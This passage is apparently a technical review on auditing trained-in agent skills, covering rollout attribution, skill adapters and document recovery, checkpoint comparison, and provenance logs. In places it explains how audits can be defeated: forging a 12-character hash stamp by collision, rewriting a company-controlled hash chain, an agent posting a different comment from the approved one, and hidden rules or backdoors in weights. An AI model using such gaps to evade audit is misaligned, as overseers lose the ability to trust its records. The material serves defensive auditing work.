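This is a modest success, because it compares a word with the same word in other responses and doesn't show which rollout taught the word. It does suggest scoring short passages, so for the code-review agent, a developer could try scoring only the sentence "no security concerns" instead of the whole review. That wouldn't help if the agent stopped searching for keys, since there would be no passage to score.

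The experiment is also narrow, covering one model family, one reinforcement learning method and one artificial word, and it is reported in a preprint by one person. A text search for QZXBT finds the behavior without any gradients. The gradient-size effect depends on how GRPO scales rewards and may differ under other methods. Nautiyal tested only GAS on individual rollouts. The results don't prove that attribution fails in larger models, but a method that gives unstable answers for an obvious planted word would need strong evidence before anyone relied on it for subtler behavior.

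### Better results when the goal is filtering

Other studies have had more success with similar scores, but used them to improve training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of self-generated data by analyzing one training round at a time. Within a round, the model trains on a fixed batch, so TracIn can estimate which records helped or hurt. The experiments used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, mostly in games and simulated control tasks.

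Dropping records with harmful scores let the agents reach the same performance in 20% to 67% fewer training rounds. Dropping records at random did worse than ordinary training, so the scores were informative. Many harmful records had a wrong advantage estimate, for example when an agent moved away from its goal and the training signal still favored the move. In an experiment on making a language model less toxic, filtering cut total running time by about three quarters. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) similarly reports that filtering usually improved a model's mathematical and social reasoning.

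These findings are compatible with Nautiyal's. A filter can help if its scores are right somewhat more often than chance, because errors partly cancel out over thousands of records. But an auditor who blames a particular rollout needs the score for that rollout to be right. Hu and colleagues say that their scores lack "a clear counterfactual interpretation", meaning the scores don't reliably show what would have happened without a given record.

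Nautiyal's comparison with Hu and colleagues' approach was unfair because the version in BehaviorTrace used only late rollouts. The bonus had ended by step 200, so that version scored zero over the whole run. The result still shows that recent rollouts can't explain a behavior learned much earlier. Hu and colleagues also found that most scores fell close to zero and became noisy as learning neared its end, so an auditor who receives only a finished model and its last rollouts would struggle to trace the model's behaviors.

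Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, extended the method across training rounds. In a moon-landing game, some samples seemed harmful at first but helped several rounds later. On two simulated robots, they compared attribution scores with the results of retraining over two rounds. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22 for their method, versus 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

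Including the effect of different future rollouts barely changed those correlations, so the feedback between model and data may matter less than one would expect. But the experiments covered only two rounds, and Liu and colleagues caution that the result may not hold elsewhere. The experiments also don't test the reuse of rollouts to train later models, which was part of the proposed feedback loop behind OpenAI's goblin metaphors.

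### Hashes cannot replace the rollouts

The tests on individual rollouts used new rollouts that Nautiyal generated from the saved checkpoint. They should have used the rollouts that trained the model, but Nautiyal's training logs had stored hashes instead of text. A hash can confirm that a given text is the original, but it can't be used to compute a gradient.

The new rollouts had not been used to train the model, so none of them could have caused its behavior, and even a perfect score would not have identified the rollouts that did. They had also never been eligible for the bonus, so the test checked for rollouts that contained QZXBT rather than rollouts that had been rewarded for it.

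With ordinary software, a developer can rarely use the checkpoint and the random seed to recreate lost text that matches the hashes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The computation depends slightly on which other requests the server handles at the same time, and a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it.

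Software settings can also change a model's output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), switching between two programs for the same attention calculation changed the text of 52% to 55% of one model's answers. Repeated runs with the same program differed less than 1% of the time. An agent's rollout also includes search results and other tool outputs, which may no longer be available.

Developers can make generation exactly repeatable if they plan for it. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an early version of this approach cut generation speed by about 61.5% and a later one by about 34%, and engineers have extended it to reinforcement learning. Making training on fixed text exactly repeatable can slow it less. *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps in runs where each step took 9% to 11% longer. *OPEN-1B* (2026) releases a model with its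 whole pre-training dataset and every checkpoint, so that outsiders can repeat any step. But both rely on training text that was saved.

Keeping the text is much simpler. If Nautiyal's 16,000 rollouts averaged 500 tokens (an invented length), they would take up about 32 megabytes, compared with about 3 gigabytes for one checkpoint of the model. Even at 20,000 tokens each, they would take up less than half as much space as the checkpoint. Privacy is a better reason than storage space for keeping only hashes, since rollouts may contain users' data. In that case, a developer could encrypt the text, give auditors supervised access, and use the hashes to show that nobody had altered it.

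Stored text still doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, studied tests that replace one token in a rollout and let the model continue, to see whether that token decided the outcome. Two identical passes gave different results for 9% to 23% of the tokens. Feeding the stored text back in as a new prompt raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. All the disagreement disappeared with software designed for repeatable results. The archive should therefore also identify the software and settings that generated the rollouts.

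### What an auditor should ask for

Suppose a developer claims to have traced the code-review agent's careless approvals to 40 rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* ends with a checklist for researchers, and the first six rows below adapt it for an auditor checking this claim. The last two rows follow from the missing rollout text and the removal test.

| Ask the developer for | The claim is doubtful if |
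|---|---|
| A ranking by gradient size alone | it finds the 40 rollouts about as well |
| A ranking by fluency, and results with fluency controlled | fluency does as well, or the effect disappears |
| The chance score and the best score possible with the stored gradients | the two are close together |
| Evidence that the gradients cover the relevant weights and tokens | the developer stored only part of each gradient without checking |
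| A target taken from the agent's real reviews | the developer wrote an example for the purpose |
| Repeats with other seeds and new samples | the verdict changes |
| The original rollouts, with their rewards | the developer had to generate new ones |
| Retraining without the 40, and without 40 random rollouts | both have about the same effect |

The request about coverage comes from a mistake in BehaviorTrace. An early version kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient. In this model, those cover about 43 entries in the token table, and QZXBT was not among them. The software still produced scores, but they could not have contained any information about the planted word's own entry.

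Another error would have been hard to spot from the final model. One run had resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the two attempts' checkpoints and answer keys. The run still passed a simple check that training had taken place. Nautiyal caught the error by checking for leftover checkpoints and comparing the number of rollouts with the number expected. An auditor can do the same if the log records both.

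A company that trained its model only once may not be able to afford to repeat the whole run. It could still draw new samples from saved checkpoints and retrain from a checkpoint saved shortly before the behavior appeared. If it has done neither, the auditor should treat the 40 rollouts as possible causes to investigate.

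## One adapter per skill, and recovering the document from it

When training changes a model's own weights, each skill is mixed with the others and with everything else the model has learned. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model and giving each skill its own adapter. *LatentSkill* and *Parametric Skills*, by Zhao and colleagues (both June 2026), use a hypernetwork to compile each skill document into a separate adapter. A company could store version 1.1.0 of its code-review document with the adapter compiled from it, and later detach or replace that adapter without changing the agent's other skills.

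An auditor may still receive an adapter without its document, or doubt that the two match. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the document from the adapter. Their success depended on whether training had stored the document's text in the adapter or had only taught the model to follow the document.

### Compiling a document into an adapter

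For each weight matrix $W$, LatentSkill's hypernetwork generates the two thin LoRA matrices, $A_s$ and $B_s$, from the skill document $s$. The model then computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_s A_s.$$

The rank $r$ is 8 here, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the two thin matrices together hold 65,536 numbers, while $W$ holds about 16.8 million. An adapter for Qwen3-8B, the main model in LatentSkill, has 21.8 million numbers in total, or about 0.3% of the model's size.

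The table compares models with no skill, with the skill document in the prompt, and with the adapter in place of the document. The ALFWorld and Search-QA numbers are percentages of tasks solved. SkillEval is a set of 100 agent tasks that each require one to three skills, scored out of 100.

| Method | Test | Model | No skill | Document in prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSkill | ALFWorld, seen split | Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 52.9 | 74.3 |
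| LatentSkill | ALFWorld, unseen split | Qwen3-8B | 47.0 | 56.0 | 69.4 |
| LatentSkill | Search-QA | Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
| Parametric Skills | ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 75.9 | 93.4 |
| Parametric Skills | ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-4B | 26.6 | 24.5 | 90.1 |
| Parametric Skills | ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 57.3 | 63.5 | 95.3 |
| Parametric Skills | SkillEval | Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 42.5 | 48.9 |
| Parametric Skills | SkillEval | Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
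| Parametric Skills | SkillEval | Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2 | 61.0 | 63.1 |

The adapters did much better than the prompted documents on household tasks. On SkillEval the improvement was small, and Qwen3.5-4B did slightly worse there with its adapters than with no skill.

The gains on household tasks in Parametric Skills may have little to do with the documents. Zhao and colleagues trained a single ordinary adapter on household tasks without a skill document, and it scored 91.2% on Qwen3-8B, close to the 93.4% for the compiled adapters. The hypernetwork's training data also included household tasks, so much of the gain could come from practice. In LatentSkill, an ordinary adapter trained on the same recorded runs as the hypernetwork scored only 45.0% on the seen split, even with the document in its prompt. The recorded runs alone therefore can't explain LatentSkill's improvement.

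An adapter's effect depends on its strength setting. On the seen split, success rose from 43.6% with the adapter off to 74.3% at a strength of 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2 (8.2% on the unseen split). An auditor who has the right document and adapter but not the strength setting can't tell whether the company is running a good agent or one that is worse than the base model. The 74.3% in the main results is also the highest value in this comparison, so the researchers may have chosen the setting using the same games they report results on.

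### What else the adapter contains

What a compiled adapter does depends on more than its document. LatentSkill's hypernetwork learned from 737 runs by OpenAI's o3 model as well as from skill documents, and habits from those runs could end up in every adapter it generates.

Adapters from this hypernetwork are mostly alike. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues compared 20 of them and found an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between adapters for different skills, where 1 means that two adapters change the weights in the same direction. After they subtracted the average adapter, only 11.6% of the total squared size remained. The shared part may encode useful general advice on acting as an agent. But if the agent in the recorded runs had been careless about leaked keys, an agent using the code-review adapter could be careless too, and the code-review document would not show it.

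If the developer keeps the hypernetwork, an auditor can easily compile the archived document again and compare the result with the adapter in use. A close match would be good evidence that the adapter came from that document, provided the auditor knows how much a one-line edit changes an adapter compared with ordinary rounding differences. This check follows from how compilation works, but neither paper tests it.

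### Longer documents lose more detail

Compilation can also lose parts of the document. Zhao and colleagues measured this on SHINE, an earlier hypernetwork whose design both methods reuse. They compared 150 skill documents of mixed length (117 to 1,136 tokens) with 150 long ones (900 to 1,139 tokens). SHINE generated an adapter for each document, and the model with that adapter predicted a passage from the document token by token, given only the correct text before each token.

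The measure was the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so lower is better. It rose most for behavioral instructions, the rules an auditor would most want to check, from 0.555 in the mixed group to 0.871 in the long group. It rose from 0.451 to 0.656 for procedures and from 0.487 to 0.548 for code. For instructions, the typical probability of the correct token therefore fell from $e^{-0.555} \approx 0.57$ to $e^{-0.871} \approx 0.42$.

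These numbers come from SHINE after a later fine-tuning stage. Before that stage, the measure stayed below 0.09 in every group, so the adapters could hold nearly all of the text. Fine-tuning the hypernetwork for other uses seems to have made it lose much of the detail, especially in long documents.

In Parametric Skills, Zhao and colleagues responded by giving extra weight in training to code, procedures and instructions. This raised the average score that a language model gave the reconstructed documents only slightly, from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100. They did not repeat the comparison by document length on their own hypernetwork, so the loss in longer documents may be smaller or larger there. Training also cut off skill text after 12,288 tokens, so any rule beyond that point would never have reached the hypernetwork.

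### Combining adapters weakens the pairing

Real tasks often need several skills at once, and combining skills makes their records harder to use. LatentSkill combined a skill for examining objects under a lamp with one for picking up and placing objects. With the two adapters added together, the agent solved 20 of 31 examining tasks, one fewer than with the examining skill alone. The two skill documents contain the same general advice, so the sum applied that advice twice. Compiling each part of the documents separately and including the shared parts once raised the total to 25.

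Zhao and colleagues got their best results by joining the documents into one text and compiling it into a single adapter. One document can't be removed from that adapter on its own, so a developer would have to compile the remaining documents again.

Their experiment on continual learning goes further, with a single global adapter that accumulates experience. Whenever the agent solves a task, the system summarizes the run as a skill, compiles it, scales the adapter to a standard size and blends it in:

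$$G_t = 0.9\, G_{t-1} + 0.1\, \bar\Delta_t.$$

Here $G_t$ is the global adapter after task $t$ and $\bar\Delta_t$ is the scaled adapter for that task. After 20 accepted tasks, the latest skill has a weight of 10%, and the first has a weight of $0.1 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 1.4\%$. Blending the adapters this way raised the score on single-skill tasks from 53.2 to 56.5, but the global adapter no longer corresponds to any one document. Because the blend is a weighted sum, a developer could still subtract a skill's share, but only with a saved copy of that skill's $\bar\Delta_t$.

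### Writing the document back

Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues measured how much of a document they recovered with a fixed checklist of its key instructions. A judge model decided whether the recovered text stated each one fully, partly or not at all:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{fully stated} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{partly stated}}{\text{all key instructions}}.$$

If a document had ten key instructions and the recovered text stated three fully and two partly, coverage would be 40%.

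They also ran most methods with another skill's adapter. Skill documents have a lot in common, so a method could score fairly well by writing a generic one. If the score stays the same with the wrong adapter, the method isn't using the adapter.

Their best method, the Executing Writer, runs the adapter instead of analyzing its numbers. They attach the skill's adapter to the frozen base model and add a second small adapter, the writer. They train only the writer, on about 11,000 adapter-document pairs, so that the combined model produces the document when asked. For a new skill, they swap in its adapter and make the same request. The table gives results for 37 skills that the writer had not seen, using adapters from LatentSkill's hypernetwork.

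| Method | Coverage, right adapter | Coverage, wrong adapter | Content the original doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the most similar training document | 26.9% | – | 66% |
| Write from words and lines that the weights point to | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Write from a learned encoding of the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and retrieved text | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |
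| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |

The learned encoding scored 22.7% with both the right adapter and the wrong one, as the first two columns show. Its score therefore came from generic text and doesn't show that it works about as well as the method above it.

The researchers also measured how much each method takes from the adapter. For a document of $|s|$ tokens, the adapter gap is

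$$\text{gap} = \frac{\log p(\text{document} \mid \text{right adapter}) - \log p(\text{document} \mid \text{wrong adapter})}{|s|}.$$

For the learned encoding, the gap was 0.001 per token, or about one bit of information over a thousand tokens, whereas identifying one of 11,000 documents takes 13.4 bits. For the Executing Writer, the gap was about 3.6 per token, or more than 5,000 bits over a thousand tokens. Part of that gap is an artifact, because a wrong adapter pushes the writer toward another document. But compared with no adapter, the right one supplied about 2,000 bits per thousand tokens.

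A document with 39% to 44% coverage is a poor substitute for the original. In one published example, the original sends animation requests to four specialized skills. The recovered version rewords the steps, adds a second tier of rules that isn't in the original, and is almost twice as long. With 39% of the content unsupported, an auditor reading a recovered code-review document couldn't tell a real rule about leaked keys from an invented one.

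The exact percentages are also uncertain. A second judge model put the same two sets of documents at 61.5% and 59.7%, and no person labelled any of the results. The researchers checked 12 disagreements between the judges and found that the second judge was too generous in about ten. But both judges ranked the Executing Writer first.

### Adapters that recite and adapters that behave

The researchers then trained adapters on individual skills without a hypernetwork. A recitation adapter is trained to print its document after a trigger phrase. For 41 skills from SkillsBench, the Executing Writer recovered 80% to 84% of the instruction sentences from small recitation adapters (rank 16) and 90% to 93% from larger ones (rank 64). With the wrong adapter it recovered 9% to 13%, because these documents share a lot of standard text. On 323 tasks, the documents recovered from the larger adapters provided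 85% to 91% of the original documents' benefit when placed in the base model's prompt.

These results are for the easiest case, in which an auditor who knows the trigger can have the adapter print the document. The adapter learned only to print it, so even a perfect copy wouldn't show that an agent using the adapter follows the rules.

A behavioral adapter is closer to what most developers would train. For each skill, the base model wrote about 240 requests and answered them with the document in its prompt. The adapter then learned to give the same answers without the document, much as models learn from archives after developers remove the skill from them.

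From these adapters, the Executing Writer recovered 1% to 2% of the instruction sentences. The wrong-adapter control scored 8.3%, so this overlap isn't evidence that the writer read anything from the adapters. Yet the adapters had learned the skills. On the 323 tasks, the base model scored 55.5% without a document and 77.0% with the original document in its prompt. With a rank-16 behavioral adapter, it scored 68.0%, which is 58% of the gain from the original document. The writers' documents from behavioral adapters restored essentially none of that gain.

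The writers had trained only on adapters that store text, so the failure doesn't prove that behavioral adapters are unreadable. A writer trained on 45 behavioral adapters for a smaller model recovered 7.3% of the content of eight new documents, compared with 1.2% when given the wrong adapters, a difference that could easily be chance. It mostly memorized its training documents. For a skill on drawing architecture diagrams, it wrote the title "AI Assistant for Code Review and Documentation", which an auditor with no other information might have believed.

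### Checking an adapter against a claimed skill

Checking whether an adapter matches a document the developer supplies is much easier. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues subtract what the adapters have in common, take the main directions in which the remainder pushes the model's output, and look up the words those directions favor. Of an adapter's top 40 words, 73% occurred in its own document and 11% in other test documents. Without the subtraction, the figures were 40% and 8%, so an auditor would want several other adapters from the same hypernetwork to work out what they have in common.

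The researchers used these words to score how well a document fits an adapter. They tested the score on 537 new adapters, comparing each with its own document and the most similar other document. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.905, meaning that a randomly chosen correct match outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Computing the score doesn't require any training or running the model.

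A list of words can't verify single instructions, because it has no order or grammar. Suppose someone changed the code-review document from "request changes if you find a leaked key" to "approve even if you find a leaked key" and compiled an adapter from the edited version. Nearly all of the characteristic words would be the same, so the adapter would probably still match the harmless original. The test compared each adapter with documents for other skills, not with altered versions of its own document. It also used only adapters from the hypernetwork, so the method may not work on behavioral adapters.

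### An agent that compares the two models

For behavioral adapters, the researchers tried a method closer to ordinary testing. They gave an AI agent access to the base model both with and without the adapter. The agent could have both play the same game, see the first step where they acted differently, and ask each for its next action in a given situation. It then wrote a skill document of up to about 800 words. The researchers gave this document to the base model and measured how much of the adapter's improvement it recovered:

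$$R = \frac{\text{success with the written skill} - \text{success of the base model}}{\text{success with the adapter} - \text{success of the base model}}.$$

On 134 new ALFWorld games, Qwen2.5-7B won 25.4% without the adapter and 81.3% with it. With skills the agent wrote in a single session, it won 58.1%, so $R = 32.7/55.9 \approx 58\%$. In a longer procedure, a stronger agent revised its drafts over five rounds, using the base model's success on practice games as feedback. This raised the recovered share to 71%.

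The controls make these results look much less impressive as evidence about the adapter.

| What the agent had | Games won with its skills | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One session: the right adapter | 58.1% | 58% |
| One session: an adapter for another task | 52.1% | 48% |
| One session: ten expert games, no adapter | 58.8% | 60% |
| One session: the task description only | 11.3% | below zero |
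| Five rounds: the right adapter | 65.3% | 71% |
| Five rounds: no adapter | 67.3% | 75% |

Over five rounds, agents without the adapter did about as well as agents with it. They scored 2.0 points higher, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The adapter had learned to imitate an expert, and a capable agent can work out most of what an expert does in a kitchen from the task and some feedback.

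A useful skill document may also misdescribe the adapter. With the adapter, the model won every game that involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object but none of the 17 that asked for two objects. The documents written over five rounds let the base model win 35% to 43% of the two-object games. A rule such as going back for the second object is good advice, but an auditor would be wrong to read it as a description of this adapter.

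### Rules that nobody could guess

Being able to run the adapter helped agents a lot when it had learned something arbitrary. One adapter converted commands for Docker, a tool for running software in containers, into configuration files. The expected files followed conventions that the agent had no other way to learn, such as a fixed project name. The base model produced exactly the right file 21.2% of the time with skills written from the right adapter, and never with skills written from the wrong one. On sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule, it scored 87.3% with the right adapter's skills and 64.5% with the wrong adapter's. On two tasks where an agent could learn the rules in other ways, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

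The researchers also hid rules in two household adapters. One made the model type "inventory" just before its winning action, and the other made it type "look" right after first picking something up. The models followed these rules while winning 87% and 85% of the games. The agent's document stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and the wrong one in none. Two agents that read ten recorded games containing the first rule never mentioned it. Two sessions are very few, but they suggest that an arbitrary habit can be easier to notice by comparing two models than by reading recorded games.

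This experiment mostly failed by the researchers' own measure, because the base model rarely carried out the rules after reading the documents. It won while following the rules in 0.5% and 5.3% of games. That matters less for an audit, because an auditor needs a correct statement of the adapter's habits, whether or not a small model can act on it.

These rules were easy to observe because they appeared in most of the games the adapted models played. If a code-review adapter skipped the check for leaked keys in only one kind of file, an agent comparing the models on a few dozen reviews would probably miss it.

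### When all the weights change together

LatentSkill describes skills trained into the main model as "irreversibly fused". The claims below about such models are partly inference, because Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues recovered documents only from adapters.

Suppose a company trains 20 skills into all of its model's weights at the same time. If it kept the checkpoint from before this training, it can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but this gives only the total change:

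$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_{20} + \Delta_{\text{other}}.$$

Nobody can recover 20 separate terms from their sum alone, because even a total of 5 could be 2 plus 3 or 7 minus 2. The separate terms may not have a clear meaning either, since what the model learns from code-review examples can depend on the other skills in the same training. An auditor could still subtract the model's weights before the whole stage from its weights afterward. If the company's only change was to merge one adapter into the weights, the difference would be that adapter's effect, apart from rounding.

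Without the earlier checkpoint, an auditor can't determine even the total. They could still test the finished model, but couldn't tell which of its habits predated the training. The agent that compared household models used only their outputs, so the same approach should work on two full checkpoints, even for an outside auditor who can only send them requests. The company would have to keep the old checkpoint runnable.

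There is direct evidence that comparing two versions can reveal what a model trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their earlier versions. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and recorded the activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. For each of the first five positions $j$, they averaged the difference:

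$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right).$$

They then translated this difference into words and also added it to the model's activations while it wrote. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes in reply to an unrelated request. An AI agent with these clues identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for agents that could only send prompts to both versions. In one case, the agent identified a model's preference for cats, acquired through subliminal learning, without asking any questions.

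The clues are more useful for identifying the broad subject than particular rules, and the agent got most of the details right for only 30% of the models. The traces also fade when the training is more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every training example, the agents' average score fell below the level needed to identify even the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left almost no readable trace. A company that trains 20 skills along with general data may therefore do much worse than 91% with this method.

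*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes many copies of one model on known subjects and trains an adapter that makes each copy answer questions about how it differs from the original. In a small test by Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues, this adapter named a hidden topic in 11 of 12 cases. An auditor who wanted to build one for a company's model would need the earlier version of that model to make the training copies.

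*Watch the Weights* works directly from the weight difference, including in models where training changed every weight. The researchers used it to find that Qwen 2.5 uses emojis more than two comparable models do, a habit they believe nobody had documented. When they used only the finished weights to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that switch off a model's safety training), detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

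The best checkpoint to keep is the one saved immediately before the skills were trained, because comparing against an older one would also pick up the effects of any training in between. An older one can still be useful. Minder and colleagues found that their agent did about as well when they compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training.

For the code-review skill, such a comparison would probably reveal the four headings for findings if only the new checkpoint uses them. It might show no difference in how often the two checkpoints look for leaked keys, because the older one may already have looked for them.

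## Provenance logs from skill version to checkpoint

Comparing two checkpoints helps an auditor only if someone recorded which one came before the skill training and what happened in between. Several systems keep such records for skills that agents load as text. Their logs cover the first part of the path from a skill document to a trained model, so a developer who trains the skill into the weights has to extend them to cover the training.

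### Logs for skills that are still text

A folder of skills shows what an agent could have used, but not what it used in a particular run. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording this in a Skill Bill of Materials, modeled on the component lists that companies keep for software. It covers a single run and lists the skills the agent could see, those it loaded, and those the system excluded, along with each skill's source and version and the related permission decisions. For a code review, it might show that the agent saw 12 skills, loaded only version 1.1.0 of the code-review skill, and received permission to post a comment.

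A developer can write this record during the run or assemble it afterwards from other logs, but those logs may lack the necessary details. Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems and found that the documented event records for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex include each skill's name but not its revision. From those records alone, an auditor could learn that the agent used the code-review skill, but not whether it did so before or after somebody deleted the item on leaked keys. GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps the text that the agent loaded, so an auditor could check whether the item was still there. The full Skill Bill of Materials is still a proposal that combines parts of existing systems.

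The researchers also tested Hermes, the agent that comes with the code-review skill. Hermes logged a skill's hash before and after each accepted edit but didn't link those hashes to the proposed edit or the approval. Its preview of a full rewrite also failed in the same way for valid and malformed proposals, yet approving a valid one still applied it. A logged approval of a rewrite would therefore not be evidence that the person had seen it.

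NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, which runs agents in training and test environments, keeps a record closer to the training data. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.skills* documentation, the software hashes the names and contents of all the files in the skill directory and adds the hash to every rollout result. This makes rollouts from different versions distinguishable even when an optimization program edits a skill in place.

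The stamp identifies which skills were available, but not which ones the agent loaded. It also appears to use one hash for the whole directory, so a new hash would show that some skill had changed but not which one. The stamp is on the rollout results, not the source datasets, so a developer who turns rollouts into training examples has to copy it into those examples.

The stamp is also too short to serve as proof. Its 12 characters carry 48 bits if they are hexadecimal digits, as is usual. That is enough to distinguish versions when nobody is trying to make them match. But someone could give a harmless skill and a harmful one the same stamp by generating trivial variations of both files until one of each matched. This would take roughly $2^{24}$, or 17 million, variations of each file, which an ordinary computer can produce quickly, so an audit log should keep the full hash.

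Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, built a more complete log for an agent that operates desktop software and writes its own text skills. The log records the task each skill came from, every edit as a separate version, and which version the agent received each time it retrieved a skill. Another model summarizes each run, and the system checks the summary against the log and removes any mention of a skill the agent never retrieved.

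These records showed that, for some tasks in the image editor GIMP, the system kept accepting edits to a skill while the agent kept failing the task that the skill came from. The final scores would not have shown this problem. Hu and colleagues don't treat the log as evidence of a skill's effect, and *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) allows claims about that effect only after controlled, repeated trials.

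### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Somebody could edit any of these logs later. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, describes an agent system whose audit log makes such edits easier to detect. When an agent tries to change a skill it has loaded, the system logs the file's hash before and after the change along with the decision to allow or refuse it, and it does so even for refused attempts. Each log entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, so the entries form a chain. If $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

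$$h_i = H(r_i,\; h_{i-1}).$$

Suppose entry 57 records that a filter rejected 90 of 400 recordings, and the company later changes the 90 to 10. This changes $h_{57}$, so it no longer matches the value stored in entry 58. If the company updates entry 58 to match, entry 59 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A company that controls the whole log can change an entry, recompute every later hash, and present a new chain with no mismatch. Metere assumes that no attacker has taken over the log's storage or the signing key, but the company being audited usually controls both. The chain is therefore useful to an outsider only if somebody outside the company holds one of its hashes. The company could send the latest hash to an auditor every evening without disclosing the entries. Any change to older entries would then produce a different hash from the one the auditor holds. The company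 could still change entries made since the last evening.

Hash chains also can't show whether an entry was true when written. If the company logged 10 rejections on the day the filter rejected 90, the chain would preserve the false number. The chain would also show no gap if a team merged the code-review checkpoint into another product and never logged the merge.

Metere proposes a separate check for unlogged actions. After a run, the system compares the actual changes to a set of files with the changes that the log lists as approved and completed. In 27,000 simulated runs, this check raised no false alarms and caught every planted fault. All the faults were of the four kinds that the check detects by design, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software works as intended. The check compares the type of action and its target but not the content. If a person approved one review comment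 and the agent posted a different one in the same place, the check would pass.

### When somebody deletes a source recording

Links between recordings and skills also matter when a recording must be deleted, for example because it contains a customer's private code. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Zep AI, that writes text skills from recorded agent runs. Each part of a skill cites the recorded events that support it. When a person deletes a recording or one of its events, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable. The service then schedules those skills for repair and removes the deleted content in the background.

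This rule works because the service stores the citations and controls whether agents can find the skill. The rule doesn't affect copies stored elsewhere. For their experiments, Chalef and colleagues exported the skills to a frozen file so that later changes in the service could not affect the results. A deletion in the service presumably wouldn't have changed that file.

Such a rule also has no effect on a trained checkpoint. If the company deletes one of the 310 code-review recordings after training, the checkpoint and every model built from it stay the same. The company can stop using those models, or it can return to the checkpoint from before the skill training, train on the other 309 recordings, and repeat any later training. A provenance log can show which models are affected, including any that other teams made by merging or distillation.

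Deletion also removes text that an auditor would need for attribution, and hashes can't replace that text. The log should at least keep an entry for each deleted recording, with the date and reason for its deletion. Otherwise, a later auditor might mistake the remaining 309 recordings for the complete training set.

### A worked record for one skill

The table below extends these logs to a skill trained into a model's weights. Its format is a synthesis, not an existing standard, and its entries are invented. It continues the code-review example, in which one training job turned checkpoint A into checkpoint B, and later fine-tuning on friendly replies produced checkpoint C.

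| Field | Example entry | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill document | version 1.1.0, full text and full hash, name of the person who approved it | which instructions the developer meant to train in |
| Generating model | checkpoint hash, system prompt, sampling settings, agent software | whether teacher and student share a base model, and which teacher to test for unwanted traits |
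| Rollouts | 400 full recordings, each with the skill's hash and a note on whether the agent loaded it | what the agent did when it had the document |
| Filters | quality filter, version 3; 310 kept, 90 rejected, with reasons | whether the selection removed a type of behavior, such as slow and careful reviews |
| Edits | original and edited copies; list of masked sentences | which skill guided each example, and which words the model learned to produce |
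| Dataset | hash and ordered list of all examples, including unrelated ones mixed in | what else in the same training could explain a behavior |
| Training run | code, settings and random seed; 60 steps requested, 60 completed | whether the training happened as planned, and how to repeat it |
| Parent checkpoint | A, with its hash; weights kept | what the model could already do |
| Child checkpoints | B, then C; no merges | which released models contain the skill |
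| Test results | without the document: B 0.90, C 0.62; with it: C 0.91 | whether the document still describes the model |

The fields are useful only if identifiers connect them. Each training example needs an identifier that leads to its original recording, and from there to the exact skill document. With SkillCore's edited recordings, an identifier may be the only connection left. In reinforcement learning, the record also needs every reward score and each rollout's group.

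The training-run entry lists requested and completed steps separately because they can differ. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models trained on competitive games, describes this problem for an early batch of runs. The configuration file set a maximum of 10 training steps, but only the original logs could establish how many steps the runs completed, which examples they used and in what order, and which checkpoint they led to. The researchers marked fields they could not recover as unavailable, which is safer for an auditor than a number copied later from the configuration file.

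Developers also have to plan the archive before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that standard methods typically discard rollouts after using them for updates.

### Checking that the log is true

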